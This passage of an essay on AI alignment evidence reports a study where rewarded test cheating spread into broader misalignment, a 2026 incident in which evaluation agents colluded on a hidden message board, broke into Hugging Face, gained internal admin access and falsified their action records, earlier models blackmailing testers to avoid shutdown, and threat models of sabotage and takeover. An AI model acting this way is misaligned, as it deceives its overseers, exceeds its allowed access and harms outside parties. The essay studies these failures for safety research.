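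One plausible explanation is that the model had read a great deal about people who cheat, many of whom are dishonest in other ways. Rewarding the cheating would then strengthen a generally dishonest character. This result fits well with Turner's advice to ask which habits a reward will strengthen, though the habits extended further than one would guess from the coding tasks.

After standard safety training on chat conversations, the model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Three other changes worked better: preventing the cheating, using a wider variety of situations in the safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, which the researchers call inoculation prompting. With inoculation prompting alone, the model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its broader misalignment fell by 75% to 90%.

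Giving a model permission to cheat presumably works because the model is then following instructions when it cheats, so rewarding it strengthens obedience. Rewarding a model for cheating when the prompt forbids it strengthens disobedience. In *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz admits the idea "sounds insane" but expects it to work on more capable models, though not fully on extremely advanced ones.

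The figures of 50% and 12% come from an experiment in which the researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat and picked environments where the cheats would succeed, so they are not estimates for models that the public uses. The experiment shows that ordinary training can turn a narrow fault into a broad one, and that changes that take little effort can prevent most of this if developers know about the cheating.

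### What the agents at Hugging Face were after

In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. Some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

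The agents turned to Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers, which they already had. Many of them had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and within hours of starting the board they had worked out what answer the test expected for each one. From the published ExploitGym paper, they inferred that the scorer would also check their records to see how they had got the answer. They spent days trying to get around this check, but OpenAI's version of the test didn't include it, so they could have had full marks by handing in the answers they had.

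The investigators used a language model to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning when they joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
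| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had been told to hack | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

When limited to one main reason per agent, the classifier gave the scorer for around 60 agents and solutions or records for roughly 30. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these labels carefully, and they consider the two reasons hard to tell apart in many cases. Cotra told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that the agents kept coordinating after they had found the answers, and turned their attention to the system that would score them.

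This is close to the behaviour Turner said would prove him wrong, a model that prefers reward to the task and tries to influence the reward signal. It falls short of his condition because many of these agents had no task they could do, so their choice is weak evidence of what they would have done with a solvable one. The scores also came from an evaluation, and nobody has shown that the agents expected them to affect their training. Still, anyone who doubted that a trained model would focus so much on how it is scored has good reason to reconsider.

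The record supports what instrumental convergence predicts about acquiring resources better than what it predicts about self-preservation. Two thirds of the sampled agents mentioned infrastructure or credentials, and some reasoned that general capabilities would be useful to the group whatever its members' tasks were. That is roughly what Omohundro and Bostrom said about resources. But several agents gave up their own runs so that the others could learn about the scorer. One of them had a large budget left and wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

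Suppose an agent thinks it has a 2% chance of passing, and that what it learns would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. Ending its run gives up 0.02 expected passes and gains 3. An agent that valued only its own score would refuse to end its run, because those 3 passes belong to others, and Omohundro's chess robot would refuse too. If the agents had goals, at least some of those goals seem to have included other agents' success, which is a reason to worry less about self-preservation and more about collusion.

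The agents also recognized that the attack was out of bounds. One refused to take part for that reason. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. Objections like these rarely had much effect. A more typical agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it." In a search of about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered telling a human what was happening, and none that tried to.

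At least a fifth of the agents showed interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. The falsified entries that the investigators found were small, obvious tests aimed at the automated scorer, not at people. But engineers rely on the same records to find out what an agent has done. Practitioners got their sense that optimization is visible from loss curves, which the training algorithm could not falsify.

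Most of the activity came from an unreleased model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as a research prototype that the company never intended to release. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved. The investigators couldn't run experiments on the prototype, and their agreement with OpenAI didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour, which is the question practitioners and theorists would most like answered.

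### Noticing, then stopping

The repairs did not go smoothly, although many practitioners would describe these events as a fault that people saw, traced and repaired. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. On July 4 their activity caused an outage, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI paused some evaluations and erased the agents' messages by switching to a fresh copy of the system they had been misusing. It approved a restart on July 7. Erasing the messages had not changed the models' tendency to write them, and by the evening of July 8 the new agents were communicating again. They attacked Hugging Face three days later.

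Stopping the agents was easier than keeping them from starting again. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once, probably because some outside process ended their runs, though the investigators don't know which. On July 13, Hugging Face cut off the rest. One agent that lost access guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait. None of this looks like agents resisting shutdown. But on the same day, other agents gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI system, and Wijk and colleagues note that the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure continued after the period they studied.

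OpenAI then changed its methods when harm appeared, as LeCun had said people would. In August it paused frontier training and moved resources into safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Its announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, attributed the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early signs that an upcoming model might reach the company's threshold for critical hacking ability. OpenAI paused again from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

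OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the resulting arrangements. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and the company's strongest models keep testing the barriers. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that a job halts automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. After a halt order, the system stops a research job's model output within 35 seconds.

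This is good evidence that a developer can switch off its own training runs and can bear the loss of doing so. It lends a little support to the practitioners who agreed with the survey statement that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI. But 35 seconds is the delay between an order and its effect. At the message board's average rate, the agents would have posted about six messages in that time. They had posted some 70,000 in the five days that Wijk and colleagues examined. A faster switch would have made almost no difference, whereas earlier detection could have prevented the whole attack, and falsified records would undermine detection.

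OpenAI has also changed its position on the burden of proof. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September, holds that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases, like those in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal the company can't yet meet. The rule would require engineers to justify continuing a run, whereas until recently they had to justify stopping one. Many theorists had been asking for this change. Elsewhere, OpenAI cites its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as calling for "extreme caution" about the rapid rise of machine intelligence.

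### Two readings from inside one company

Jan Leike and Evan Hubinger both work on alignment at Anthropic, and they agree about most of the evidence. Leike was nervous in early 2025. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he recalls that the first models with heavy reinforcement learning lied, hacked test cases and would usually blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. He wrote an internal memo about it, which he says "didn't age well".

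Leike changed his mind because simple repairs worked. Anthropic measures alignment mainly with an auditing agent, a model that tries to draw another model into misbehaving while a third model judges the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better on this measure than the models of four months earlier, and Opus 4.5 did better still. To reduce blackmail and similar behaviour, Leike's colleagues wrote some example data and reinforcement learning prompts, and the rate fell to essentially zero and stayed there. When Opus 4.5 showed signs of recognizing tests, they traced much of this to one dataset and removed that dataset. The final model recognized fewer tests and also misbehaved less, whereas one would expect it to misbehave more if it had been behaving well only because it knew it was being tested.

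Leike still considers the problem unsolved for models whose work people can't follow. He writes that improving such a model would feel like raising a score that nobody can fully trust or see behind. He proposes building a model that is about as good as people at alignment research, whose work they can still check, and having it work on the harder problem.

Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, from November 2025, starts from an even more favorable view of current models. He thinks the values of Claude 3 Opus, if extended and refined, might be preferable to those of a typical human. If alignment only required training away faults that developers can easily detect, such as reward hacking, he would expect them to succeed. He remains very worried because he thinks developers have not yet faced the hard cases.

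He is unusually specific about what has moved him. In early 2024 he gave probabilities for three routes to catastrophic misalignment:

| Route | Early 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining alone produces a misaligned model | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning brings out a bad persona | 10–15% | no new figure |
| Long-term tasks in the world select for power-seeking agents | 20–25% | no new figure |

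Pretraining has scaled up greatly without producing an agent with goals of its own, so he lowered that figure. Bad personas have appeared, but only ones that are evident from their reasoning. He thought developers had done too little training on long real-world tasks to test the last route. If the three risks are independent and the two lower rows did not change, the midpoints of the ranges give a total of 37% in 2024 and 34% in 2025. On those assumptions, nearly two years of mostly good news lowered the total by only three points, because the news concerned the route he feared least.

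Hubinger changed one figure in response to evidence and named the kind of training that would test another. Theorists are sometimes accused of holding a view that no evidence could change, as Barnett and colleagues accused Yudkowsky and Soares, but that criticism doesn't apply to him. A practitioner could fairly complain that the largest risk on his list has the least evidence so far.

### Whether repairs carry over

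Leike credits most of the work on blackmail to Jon Kutasov, who published *Teaching Claude Why* with colleagues in May 2026. Its findings bear on how much to trust a score of zero. The researchers trained older Claude models in several ways and checked each method on a test of fictional dilemmas and on separate audits. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the audit results. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, a rather different task, cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped, as did stories about AIs that behave well.

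Practitioners would call the failed version overfitting, with the separate audits as the held-out data. So the claim that developers "saw, traced and repaired" a fault doesn't establish whether they tested the repair on cases unlike the original, which they can often do. Chat-based safety training failed that test in the reward hacking study, and the ethical advice passed a version of it.

The study is awkward for theorists for a different reason. Yudkowsky argued that abilities would carry over to new situations better than goals, but here something that at least resembles a value carried over from giving advice to taking action after fairly modest training. The result comes from older models and fictional dilemmas, so it doesn't cover the situation he had in mind, a system powerful enough that its good behaviour no longer depends on what people can do to it. It does show that poor generalization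 isn't a fixed property of gradient descent, and that the choice of training data matters a great deal.

In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, writing about the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, gave a gloomier summary. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic had published *Teaching Claude Why* seven months earlier, so the better methods had evidently not settled the matter. Lindsey gave no rates, however, and "often" is consistent with both findings.

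Lindsey's remark supports theorists' long-standing claim that developers can't infer from a clean set of tests that a model will behave well elsewhere, at least if repairs are narrow. But a mix of good and bad behaviour fits Sohl-Dickstein's picture of erratic failures about as well as it fits a hidden goal. Distinguishing the two would take evidence about why a model misbehaves outside the repaired cases and whether it does so in a consistent direction.

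Newer models are better aligned on Leike's measure, and *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) finds more capable models more aligned on several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Serious failures can become more common even as models improve. If the rate of serious misbehaviour falls from 1 in 1,000 tasks to 1 in 10,000 while the number of tasks grows a hundredfold, there will be ten times as many incidents. The harm grows faster still if agents can also do more in each incident. The boat of 2016 did no damage even though it cheated all the time, while the agents of July 2026 broke into another company.

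### How many failures people can afford

Commenters on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* disagreed most sharply about whether people can learn from failures. One reader argued that they can, as they do when a bridge falls down. In this reader's view, AI had improved smoothly, so no single new model would be able to seize control, and each aligned model could help supervise the next, which would be only slightly cleverer. The reader also drew a lesson that theorists resist, which is that people should have less confidence in the theory that predicted ruthless optimization, because AI over the past few years had not looked like that.

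Hubinger accepted that one model was unlikely to take over directly, but he was more worried about a misaligned model sabotaging safety research. Developers will probably use each model to help build its successor, so a misaligned model could pass on its aims and leave the takeover to a more capable system. The agents on the message board did something faintly similar. The agent that had started the board passed its notes to a newly launched agent with a much larger budget, which then organized hundreds of others. However, OpenAI had given both agents the same task, and nobody had trained the new one to share its predecessor's aims.

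He also doubted that each new model would be only slightly cleverer than the last, because progress is exponential and the gaps would grow. Another commenter replied that this depends on the unit. If successive models can handle tasks that take a person 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, the gaps grow when measured in hours but stay the same when measured in doublings. Both units are valid, but the more useful one here is whichever better predicts whether one model can catch the next one's mistakes. Researchers can study this by having weaker models supervise stronger ones on problems to which the researchers know the answers. Hubinger favours a related test, described in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, in which researchers deliberately produce misaligned models and see which repairs work.

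Ajeya Cotra changed her mind in the opposite direction from Leike. She had expected the Hugging Face investigation to find a few agents that had separately escaped and were looking for answers. Afterward, she called it far more severe than any misalignment incident previously made public. She thought it was more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to an AI takeover, and that within another six months agents would probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. A practitioner might say more simply that the agents were trying very hard to pass a test, and that sharing information and deceiving the scorer were useful for that. That is a fair description of the evidence, and Omohundro made the same argument about the chess robot.

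Only one of the two descriptions would still fit if agents kept gathering resources and hiding their actions after the task that called for it was over. *Progress Report March* (2026), METR's report for March to June 2026, found that agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small group of agents running without human knowledge. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had sought long-term power. The July incident soon afterwards was much larger, but every purpose that the investigators found in the agents' reasoning led back to a test that OpenAI had given them or to helping other agents with their tests.
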